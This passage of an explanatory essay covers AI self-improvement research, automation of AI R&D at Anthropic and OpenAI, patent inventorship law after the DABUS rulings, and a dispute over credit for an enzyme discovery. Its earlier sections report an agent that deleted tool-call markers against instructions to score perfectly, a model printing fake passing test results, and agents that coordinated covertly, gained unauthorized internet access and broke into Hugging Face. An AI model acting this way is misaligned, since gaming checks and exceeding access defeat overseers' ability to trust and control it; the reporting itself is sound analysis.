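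The Mirror Loop experiment shows what happens near the bottom. Models from three companies criticized and rewrote their own answers for ten rounds. With no outside check, the amount of new information in each revision fell by 55 per cent, and the models increasingly just rephrased themselves. After a single outside check in the third round, their revisions added more new information again.

Self-evaluation can also make a model worse. Suppose a model trains on its most confident answers, and it is very confident of a false belief but unsure of a true one. It will train on the false belief and become even more certain of it. Chen and colleagues call this a self-confirming loop and report that it happens when models are rewarded for confidence.

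A-Evolve-Training partly escaped this problem. It ran the later training of a language model for several weeks without human intervention, choosing data, starting training runs and deciding which changes to keep. It came 8th of about 4,000 entries on a public leaderboard, scoring 0.86 against 0.87 for the best human entry. Partway through, its internal score kept reaching new highs while its external score did not move. The system detected this and began to treat a high internal score as a warning. It could detect the fault only because it had a second measure that it didn't control.

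### A perfect score without a solution

The Darwin Gödel Machine produced a clear case of a system that raised its score without doing its task better. When its input was very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a command to run tests, followed by results showing that they had all passed, without running anything. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues set the system to correct this fault.

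The agent's software put special markers in the record whenever the agent really used a tool, so that an evaluator could detect invented tool calls automatically. A model that invented a tool call would imitate the record, markers included, so the evaluator counted an invention whenever the markers appeared in the model's own text. An agent could score at most 2 points, which it got if the evaluator found no inventions and the model used tools every time.

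One agent scored 1.67 by reducing the fault. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but its model still invented tool calls. The agent had removed the code that wrote the markers, although it had been instructed not to change them. The model then had no markers to imitate, so the evaluator found none.

The agent need not have meant to cheat. It had replaced the markers with a tidier way of recording tool use, which a programmer might do in good faith. A search that selects for high scores will favour such a change whatever the reason for it. The result is similar to that in Ashby's example, where the police stop recording crimes.

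Zhang and colleagues, not the system, wrote the scoring rule. They hid the checking code from the agent because they had found that this kind of manipulation happened more often when the agent could see it. But the agent could still edit the record on which the rule depended, which was enough to raise its score. If it could have edited the rule as well, the best possible modification would have been a line that always returned 2.0, and no further improvement would have raised the score.

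A machine may still be able to improve its own standard. The reviewers in the Red Queen Gödel Machine get better at reviewing, as measured against a set of examples that people have already judged and the system can't alter. But as the agents produce work unlike those examples, a reviewer can keep its high score on the old cases and be wrong about the new ones. Someone then has to judge some of the new work and add it to the examples.

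## How much of AI research still depends on people

The agents in these experiments rewrote their own software, but the language models inside them mostly stayed the same. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI do the much larger job of making new language models. In 2026 both companies published figures on how much of this work their AI systems do.

The designer's six tasks all have counterparts in AI research. People or machines must decide what the next model should be good at, think of ways to achieve it, and run experiments to find out which ways work. They must also write the code and run the training, repair what breaks, and coordinate the work of hundreds of people and programs.

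### What Anthropic and OpenAI measure

Code is the easiest part of AI research to count. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the AI-written share of Anthropic's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The paper's 22 authors include researchers at both companies. A headline in The Decoder, *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, gives a higher figure. The typical Anthropic engineer also added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

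Writing code is part of building, so we can learn little from these numbers about the other tasks. An engineer who describes a program in two sentences and then checks the result carefully supplies both the idea and the judgement, even though she writes none of the code.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index that covers more of the work. It measures the share of AI research and development that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does the work and people supervise it only at a high level. The share rose from about 1 per cent early in the year to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic did not find full autonomy in any part of the work it measured. Anthropic's models made the ratings and may be too generous to work that resembles their own, so the rise is more informative than the level, provided the rating standard stayed the same.

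OpenAI announced in the same month that it had an automated "research intern". In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company explains that it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its evidence comes from records of how its research staff use coding agents:

- By mid-August the agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work.
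- They did more of every kind of research work in August than in January, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning remained a minimal part of their output.
- Their success rate generally rose between January and July. But in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once.

eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure of 3.1 shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Ten agents that each spend eight hours failing at the same repair add ten days to the total.

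The figure for planning may instead understate the influence of agents. OpenAI sorted the output by a list of research tasks from the research group Epoch AI, whose paper *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* suggests using company records this way. OpenAI then measured each category in tokens, the fragments of words that a language model produces. A program may take 50,000 tokens, while advice not to write it may take ten. However, OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

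The intervention figure probably overstates how independent the agents would be across all research, because researchers presumably give them tasks they expect them to manage. An AI system also judged whether the agents had succeeded, and OpenAI left out cases with unclear outcomes.

Agents have taken over some maintenance and coordination too. OpenAI's researchers now post fewer requests for technical help, and one team has stopped holding troubleshooting sessions. Agents also start other agents and give them parts of a job. According to Chan and colleagues, in July 2026 roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on security tests began to coordinate through a makeshift message board. They gained access to the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Simondon thought a group of open machines needs a human conductor. These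 agents coordinated without one, but they did things nobody had asked for, and OpenAI had to shut down part of its training infrastructure and restore it with tighter restrictions.

### How much faster the research goes

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how much AI raises researchers' productivity. In a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, technical workers reported that AI made them between 1.4 and 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff reported a gain of about 4 times from Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company described in April 2026.

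People are poor judges of how much AI tools speed up their work. In a trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers took longer with AI tools but believed that the tools had saved them time. METR (2026) considered a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report weak evidence, partly because reliable answers are hard to get. It also criticized the survey's sample size, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them.

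Even an accurate figure for how much AI speeds up researchers' work would not show how much it speeds up research. Suppose a project needs ten days of programming and ten days of waiting for experiments. If AI makes the programming four times as fast, the project takes 12.5 days instead of 20, so it goes 1.6 times as fast. If the programming took no time at all, the project would still need ten days for the experiments, so it would go only twice as fast.

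Nobody knows how well this example fits AI research. Anthropic estimated that its staff would need to become about 40 times more productive, roughly ten times the gain it observed, to double overall progress. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and suggests that a gain of about 5 times would be enough. Redwood's number is also a guess, but it may be closer to the truth, because a researcher with more time to think can choose better experiments and may need fewer of them.

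According to a summary by Globaia, METR, an outside organisation, examined Anthropic between August and October 2026 using internal data, test scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised METR. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speedup to AI, with substantial uncertainty, and most of this came from AI that helped researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

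This is better evidence than a company's survey of its own employees, since METR could compare several kinds of data. But AI probably speeds up progress most on well-specified tasks.

### Research without a clear test

Agents do best when they can quickly find out whether an attempt has worked. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people at optimization problems, such as making a program run faster, even when people have 8 to 40 hours. The same models solve few complicated debugging problems. Each attempt at optimization gets a score, but a fault in a training run may have dozens of possible causes, and a change that makes the symptom disappear may not have removed the fault.

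Open-ended questions are harder still. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026), agents worked on the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, and the judges already knew how they would have answered the questions. But the study does show that an agent can carry out a whole project without producing research that experts accept.

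A month later, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that automated researchers had mitigated ten alignment failures, in which a model behaves in ways its developers don't want. The results may differ from the earlier study's because the problems were of a different kind. An agent can often test how frequently a known failure still happens, but people first have to recognise the behaviour as a failure and describe it.

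Some evidence suggests that AI can also judge what to do next. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 per cent of the time. Claude models from 2025 only matched people, at 50 per cent. If this result holds up outside the company, judging experiments will not remain a purely human task for long. But choosing the next step in a project is easier than deciding which project is worth a year's work, because the results arrive sooner and the aim is already clear.

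### When a feedback loop sustains itself

Whether people still take part in AI research is a different question from whether its improvements feed on themselves. Suppose that each unit of improvement makes researchers productive enough to find r further units. One unit from outside the loop then leads to a total of

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

if r is below 1. The total is 2 units when r is 0.5 and 10 when r is 0.9. When r is 1 or more, the total grows without limit for as long as r stays there.

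The value of r does not depend only on how much of the work machines do. It could be above 1 in a loop where people do half the work, or 0.2 in one where machines do all of it but have already found most of the good ideas.

Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate where AI research stands. In their simplest calculation, r is the product of three quantities:

1. *The return to research.* They take this to be 1, so in the long run 10 per cent more research effort makes algorithms 10 per cent more efficient. An efficient algorithm needs less computing to train a model of a given ability.
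2. *The effect of efficiency on ability.* They measure ability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. A 10 per cent gain in efficiency adds about 0.6 points.
3. *The effect of ability on research effort.* This is the amount by which one more point on the index raises the productivity of research.

The loop sustains itself if each point raises productivity by at least 15 per cent. A gain of 0.6 points then adds nearly 10 per cent to research effort, which leads to another 10 per cent gain in efficiency, and so on.

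To see whether AI has reached this threshold, Cunningham and colleagues compare two Claude models 16 points apart, one from February 2025 and one from 2026. If AI made staff four times as productive between the two models, each point raised productivity by about 9 per cent. Dividing 9 by 15 puts r at 0.6, so the loop would turn one unit of improvement into 2.5. But Cunningham and colleagues think a fourfold gain is very likely too high. If the gain was only twofold, each point raised productivity by about 4 per cent, r was about 0.3, and the loop would turn one unit into 1.4. AI would have reached the threshold only if it had made staff roughly ten times as productive.

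This suggests that AI research did not sustain its own acceleration over the period, but small changes to the inputs can reverse the result. The return of 1 assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold. With the same growth in effort, the return would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7 per cent, which is below 9. But effort may now be growing much faster, which would lower the return and raise the threshold again, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

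The average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out a self-sustaining loop in the near future. But they expect it might bring only a spurt of progress. If one part of training runs at 50 per cent of its possible efficiency, AI can at most double that part's efficiency. Further progress must then come from other parts, which AI may be less able to improve. The loop might also make models much better at programming and mathematics but not at work whose success is hard to measure.

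### People inside a self-sustaining loop

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar condition by another route and shows more clearly where people come into it. He writes the number that corresponds to r as

R = χa/σ.

Here a is how strongly a small gain in AI's research ability would raise the productivity of later research if nothing got in the way, χ is the fraction of this gain that survives testing, approval and training to reach the next model, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. If a is 3, χ is 0.5 and σ is 2, then R is 0.75 and each improvement leads to a smaller one. If the company raises χ to 0.8 by getting more of its good results into the next model, R rises to 1.2.

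χ, which Burtsev calls "operational closure", does not measure how few people are involved. It can be high in a laboratory where people quickly check and adopt the agents' best ideas, and low in one that runs without people if most of its results fail when someone tries to use them. Removing people therefore strengthens the loop only if they were delaying good improvements or letting bad ones through.

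Each pass through the loop also takes time. If an improvement takes six months to reach the next model and R is 1.2, its effects can grow by a factor of at most 1.2 every six months, or 1.44 a year, however fast the agents work in between. More chips and more staff can also produce rapid progress even when R is below 1, so a steep curve on a benchmark doesn't prove that the loop sustains itself.

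Several companies together can pass the threshold even if none of them would alone. Suppose each of two companies gains 0.7 units of further improvement for every unit it improves and 0.4 for every unit the other improves. If both improve by one unit, each gains 1.1 units in the next round. Researchers could in principle measure this form of what Ellul described as the growth of technique as a whole.

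Burtsev chose the numbers in his scenarios to show how different the outcomes can be, not to estimate R for today's AI research. In one scenario, R rises slightly above 1 and falls back well before AI reaches human level, because progress gets harder. In another, R never reaches 1, but feedback still shortens the time to superintelligence from 96 years to 74.

### If machines did all the research

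Chan and colleagues ask what would happen once AI research is fully automated. They assume that doubling the quality of the software is equivalent to doubling the number of automated researchers, because either the same chips can run more of them or each one is more capable. Progress then accelerates if the extra researchers more than offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated this balance from the history of three areas of AI research. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, and any value above 1 means that progress accelerates. In the equation dI/dt = c·Iᵏ, the average of their results corresponds to a k of about 1.39, so each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months, and a year's progress at today's rate would take about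 five weeks.

This should not be read as a forecast. In two of the three areas, the 90 per cent interval includes values below 1, at which progress would slow. The historical data also come from years in which computing power grew quickly, so Ho and Whitfill may have credited better ideas with gains that depended on more chips. The projected growth is hyperbolic and would reach infinity after about 19 months, so the equation must fail before then.

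A shortage of automated researchers would probably not limit AI research. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. An agent uses about 500,000 tokens for a day's research work, so the company could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, if expert-level systems need no more computing power than present ones. But these researchers would also need chips for their experiments, and a large training run can take three months or more. They might get around these limits by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, though Chan and colleagues say nobody has direct evidence on how far such methods can go.

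### Whether the human share will vanish

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first helps with programming, then takes over parts of projects and finally runs the whole research cycle. One professor expected people to become the bottleneck and companies to "try to remove the humans, by all means". A researcher at a leading company thought human time would stop limiting progress once models could reliably rank their own answers.

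Fifteen of the 25 distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and many expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them said the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, as Ashby would have. A PhD student argued that nobody can recognize a revolutionary idea in advance, and that models tend to learn what is typical of their data rather than the rare exception. Experienced scientists also struggle to recognize such ideas, which is a reason to expect slow progress from both machines and people, but people would keep their share of the work only if they remained better at it than machines.

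Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automation, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The company researchers had watched earlier objections fail, but their employers also benefit when investors expect rapid progress. The sample can't show who is right, because Field and colleagues did not choose people at random, and most of the 182 they invited did not take part. The interviews also predate the systems of 2026.

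Forecasts from 2026 put full or nearly full automation of AI research quite close. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, still working under human supervision, by March 2028. In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. Chan and colleagues say that some tentative extrapolations have AI completing research projects of several months by mid-2028.

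The extrapolations rely on METR's measure of the longest tasks, in human working time, that AI can complete about half the time. If a system can manage 16-hour tasks, five more doublings would bring it to 512 hours, or about three months of work. This would take 15 months at the recent rate of one doubling every three months, and almost three years at the older rate of one every seven months. Even then, the system would complete about half of such projects, and someone or something would still have to check which ones had succeeded.

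Even if we could forecast automation correctly, we would not know how fast AI will improve. In August 2025 METR asked forecasters to estimate the chance of a threefold acceleration in effective compute by 2029. Effective compute combines computing power with better algorithms. The median estimate was 20 per cent among experts and 8 per cent among people with a record of accurate forecasting. These estimates are now old, but the question is the right one for anyone who expects chips or experiments to hold research back.

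It may also be hard to recognize the change when it comes. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that existing evidence is not enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research. The companies hold the best records and decide what to publish. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standard reports. They also warn that people who do less of the research may lose the expertise to notice faults in it, which is Bainbridge's argument applied to laboratories.

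In the most extreme future that Anthropic describes, AI improves itself fully and only computing power limits the pace, according to The Decoder. Such a system would still depend on people for its chips, buildings and electricity until machines could supply those too. People can also refuse to have the buildings near them. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition in the United States led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

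## Who counts as an inventor in patent law

A company that automates its research still has to name people as the inventors on its patents. A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually for up to 20 years, and the right to a patent belongs first to the inventor. If an American patent names the wrong people and nobody corrects it, a court can hold it invalid. Lawyers have therefore had to define an inventor more exactly than Lovelace or Samuel defined origination, and since 2018 they have had to apply their definitions to a machine.

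### Conception

American courts decide who invented something by asking who conceived it. Conception is the forming in the inventor's mind of a definite and permanent idea of the complete invention, as it will work in practice. The wording comes from a treatise of 1890 and still appears in the USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), from the US Patent and Trademark Office. The test has several requirements:

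- The idea must be a particular solution. A general goal or a research plan is not enough.
- It must include every feature that the patent claims.
- It must be clear enough that someone with ordinary skill could carry it out without extensive research or experiment.
- The inventor must be able to describe it in detail, because otherwise she can't prove later that she had it.

Lawyers call making an invention work "reduction to practice". Someone who only builds or tests an invention hasn't conceived it, because somebody else already had the complete idea.

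The leading case, from 1994, concerned AZT, the first drug approved for HIV. Scientists at Burroughs Wellcome thought of using it against the virus and sent it to the US National Institutes of Health, where scientists showed that it worked in human cells. The company was drafting a patent application before it had the results. Firms that wanted to sell cheaper versions argued that the government scientists were inventors too. The court disagreed on five of the six patents, because the company's scientists already had a complete idea and didn't need to know that it would work. It sent the sixth patent, about the drug's effect on patients' immune cells, back for further argument.

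Of the designer's six tasks, supplying the design is the closest to conception. Setting the goal doesn't count as conception, and judging the result usually doesn't either. Ashby might have divided the credit differently, since in his account the tests provide the information about which candidate is good.

In some fields, however, nobody can have a complete idea until an experiment succeeds. An American court held in 1991 that a scientist who knows only what a gene does has not yet conceived of it. She must also know its structure, or another way to distinguish it from other genes, and in practice she may have to isolate it first.

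### The DABUS rulings

Stephen Thaler, an American technologist, built an AI system called DABUS, short for Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience. He applied for patents on two inventions, a food and drink container based on fractal geometry and a light beacon that flashes in a new way to attract attention, and named DABUS as the sole inventor of both. According to Jones Day's *Federal Circuit Affirms Patent Inventors Must Be Human, Not AI* (2022), he claimed that neither he nor any other person met the usual criteria for inventorship.

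The US Patent Office refused the applications, and Thaler sued. The appeal court's reasoning in the Federal Circuit's *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) is short:

1. Under the Patent Act, an inventor is an "individual" who invented or discovered something.
2. In American statutes, "individual" normally means a human being unless Congress indicates otherwise.
3. Congress gave no such indication here. The Act refers to an inventor as "himself or herself", never as "itself".
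4. So an inventor must be human.

Thaler pointed out that, under the Act, a patent can't be denied because of how the invention was made. The court answered that this rule concerns how people invent, not who can be an inventor. The court's reasoning didn't depend on what DABUS did, so the result would have been the same for a machine far cleverer than any person. Inside Global Tech (2022) notes that the court left open whether an AI system can contribute to conception.

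Thaler also lost in Britain, where the UK Supreme Court unanimously dismissed his appeal in December 2023. The UK Patents Act defines the inventor as "the actual deviser of the invention". IPwars' *UKSC rejects Thaler and DABUS* (2023) reports that Lord Kitchin ruled that the deviser must be a natural person, though "deviser" might seem to fit a machine better than "individual" does.

Thaler had also argued that he was entitled to the patents because he owned DABUS, much as a farmer who owns a cow also owns her calf. The court replied that the rule about calves applies to physical things, and an invention isn't one. Gowling WLG's *Patent applications must identify human inventors* explains that, as a result, nobody can obtain a UK patent for an invention that has no human inventor.

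In a passage quoted in NIPC Law's *The Supreme Court's Judgment in DABUS* (2023), Lord Kitchin made clear that he was not deciding whether advances that machines generate autonomously should be patentable, or whether the law should widen the meaning of "inventor" to include machines.

He didn't decide whether DABUS had invented anything either. He thought the patent office was right to take Thaler's statements at face value, and remarked that the outcome might well have been different if Thaler had claimed that he was the inventor and had used DABUS as a sophisticated tool. That claim might have been true, since Thaler built DABUS and decided that its output was worth patenting. The courts didn't need to find out, so we can learn very little from their rulings about what machines can do.

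### South Africa, Australia and Germany

South Africa granted Thaler a patent in July 2021 with DABUS as the inventor. Its patent office checks an application's forms but not whether the invention deserves a patent, so the grant carries little weight. The grant is also of limited use abroad. An applicant filing in the United States can normally claim the date of an earlier foreign application, but the USPTO rejects the claim if that application names an AI system as the only inventor.

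Thaler had a more interesting success in Australia in the same month. Justice Jonathan Beach of the Federal Court compared "inventor" with words such as "computer" and "dishwasher", which can mean a person or a thing that does the job. He asked, "Why cannot our own creations also create?" Like Turing's reply to Lovelace, this question leaves anyone who treats people and machines differently to justify doing so. But Beach was deciding what the word could mean, and he too relied on Thaler's account of DABUS. Five judges overturned his ruling in April 2022 because they thought the right to a patent must start with a person under Australian law. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal.

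In 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice required a human inventor but allowed Thaler to name himself, with a note that he had prompted DABUS to create the invention. The judges thought that, as far as science now knows, no system looks for technical solutions without any human preparation or influence. This is probably right, but it makes the standard for human inventorship very easy to meet. Somebody has prepared every machine, so a person could claim whatever a machine produced, even if people had "put in" the result only in the weakest sense, that it resulted from what they did.

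### The Patent Office's guidance

Hardly anyone names a machine as the inventor. Patent offices much more often deal with a person who used AI and names herself. The US Patent Office issued guidance on such cases in February 2024. As Digital Policy Alert's *Patent and Trademark Office released Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* notes, it applied the Pannu factors, a test that courts use to decide which members of a team are joint inventors. Under this test, each person must:

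- contribute significantly to conception or reduction to practice;
- make a contribution that is not insignificant in quality compared with the whole invention;
- do more than explain well-known ideas or the current state of the art to the real inventors.

In effect, the patent office treated the AI system as a collaborator that could not be named as an inventor, and asked whether the person had contributed enough to count as a joint inventor.

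The USPTO withdrew this guidance in November 2025 under a new director, John Squires, and now treats AI systems as instruments, like laboratory equipment or research databases. Because an AI system cannot be a co-inventor, the Pannu factors do not apply to a person who works alone with one. She is the inventor if she conceived the invention under the ordinary test. If several people work with an AI system, the factors still apply among them.

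Garg and Chagoya Cortés (2026), in *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions (November 2025)*, call the new guidance a significant policy shift. Rich and Borella (2025) think the rules have stayed the same. They point out that both versions of the guidance rest on the same court decisions, and attribute the revision to a new administration that wants examiners to be more flexible and grant more patents.

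Rich and Borella seem to be right about the law, but the change could still affect who gets a patent. On paper the new test is stricter for someone working alone, because a sole inventor must have conceived the whole idea rather than just part of it, as a joint inventor can. In practice it may be more lenient, because the patent office accepts that an AI system can generate ideas and still be a tool, and it presumes that the people named in an application are the true inventors.

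The office cites an 1853 ruling on the telegraph to support its comparison with tools. The court held that Samuel Morse kept his rights even though he had sought information and advice from others. But Morse combined what he learned himself. If someone had given him a complete design, that person would have been the inventor. An AI system can also produce a complete design, and the guidance leaves unclear whether the person who receives it has conceived anything.

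### A chemist and an AI system

Suppose a chemist wants an additive that stops white paint from turning yellow in sunlight. She describes the problem to an AI system, which returns the structure of a new molecule, a recipe for making it and a reason to expect it to work. She recognizes that the idea is good. A technician makes the molecule, and it works.

The technician isn't an inventor, because he only reduced the idea to practice. The chemist had only a goal before the answer arrived, and although she then had a complete and definite idea in her mind, she got it by reading the answer. If a human colleague had sent her the same message, the colleague would be the inventor. Since no human colleague sent it, either she is the inventor or nobody is.

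Under the 2024 guidance, recognizing a useful output was not necessarily enough to make someone an inventor, especially if any competent chemist could see its use. The 2025 guidance does not cover this case, but it does cover plants. In 2012 an American court refused a patent to a man who had noticed two exceptional oak trees and propagated them, because he had not helped to create them. The USPTO applies the same rule to plants that people develop with AI. This suggests that the chemist did not invent the molecule either, but a court need not follow the comparison, because plants have their own section of the Patent Act.

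Small changes to the example can affect whether the chemist counts as an inventor. Suppose the system suggests a molecule that resists sunlight but won't dissolve in paint, and the chemist works out which group of atoms to replace. She has a good claim to have invented the new molecule, because its final structure was her idea. She might also have a claim if she had worked out the important part of the structure and put it in her request.

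It is harder to say whether she is an inventor if the system proposes 400 molecules and she has a robot test them all. Choosing one from 400 is a selection of about 8.6 bits in Ashby's sense, and she arranged the tests that made the selection. But in the AZT case the court credited the people who had the idea before the tests, and in this example no person did, because the AI system supplied the winning molecule.

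The chemist may never have to answer these questions, because the patent office will normally accept her as the named inventor. A rival trying to overturn her patent could ask a court for the records of her conversation with the AI system, but most patents never reach a court. Thaler lost because he said that no person had invented his container and beacon. Other applicants have good reason to describe AI as a tool, so patent records are poor evidence of how much machines contribute to inventions.

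### The dispute over an enzyme system

Scientists had a similar argument over credit in September 2026. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that the AI model had made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system is built around a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. A series of repeated DNA sequences lies next to the enzyme's gene and resembles the pattern that led biologists to the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

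Press reports and the company's own accounts describe the work as follows:

1. Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to search a huge database for interesting new reverse transcriptases. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), they supplied five examples.
2. About 950 Claude agents worked in parallel for 21 hours. Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA* reports that they identified more than 200,000 of these enzymes, studied about 3,500 candidates and chose the best 20.
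3. One agent noticed the repeats beside an unusual enzyme gene in jumbo phages, which are large viruses that infect bacteria. It examined their spacing, searched the scientific literature and wrote a report.
4. Human scientists did the laboratory work. Nobody yet knows what the system does.

Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. He had found the enzymes in 2022, and a 2023 patent application names him as a co-inventor. Anthropic said Claude's key contribution was to identify the repeats and a partner protein. Mestre said his group had identified both more than a year earlier. They had not published these findings, but they had shared drafts and results with Claude while using it for their own work.

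If Claude learned of the system from those drafts, the credit for finding it belongs to Mestre's group. Under a similar rule in patent law, a person who gets a complete invention from someone else is not its inventor. But Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists could not see them. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Mestre says he can't show that the company took his work.

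Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, thinks people probably guided the search more than the word "autonomous" suggests. He observed that four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists. The Irish Times notes that the team did not publish its exact prompts. These matter because a request for interesting new enzymes is only a research plan, which would not amount to conception, but if the scientists had asked for enzymes with repeats beside them, they would have supplied much of the answer themselves.

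Claude may also have found the system independently, as scientists often do when they work on the same problem. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that, according to records of the agents' work, Claude recognized the repeats by examining the DNA directly. Mestre doubts that agents could have found the system so quickly without help, because it is rare and its RNA genes are hard to distinguish from random sequences. But agents that can examine thousands of candidates in a day have a good chance of finding something rare.

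The records are good evidence that Claude did more than recite a memorized result, but weaker evidence that it had no help, since a model that had already learned about such repeats might be more likely to notice them. To settle that, someone outside Anthropic would need to examine the prompts, the training data, and what the agents did during those 21 hours.
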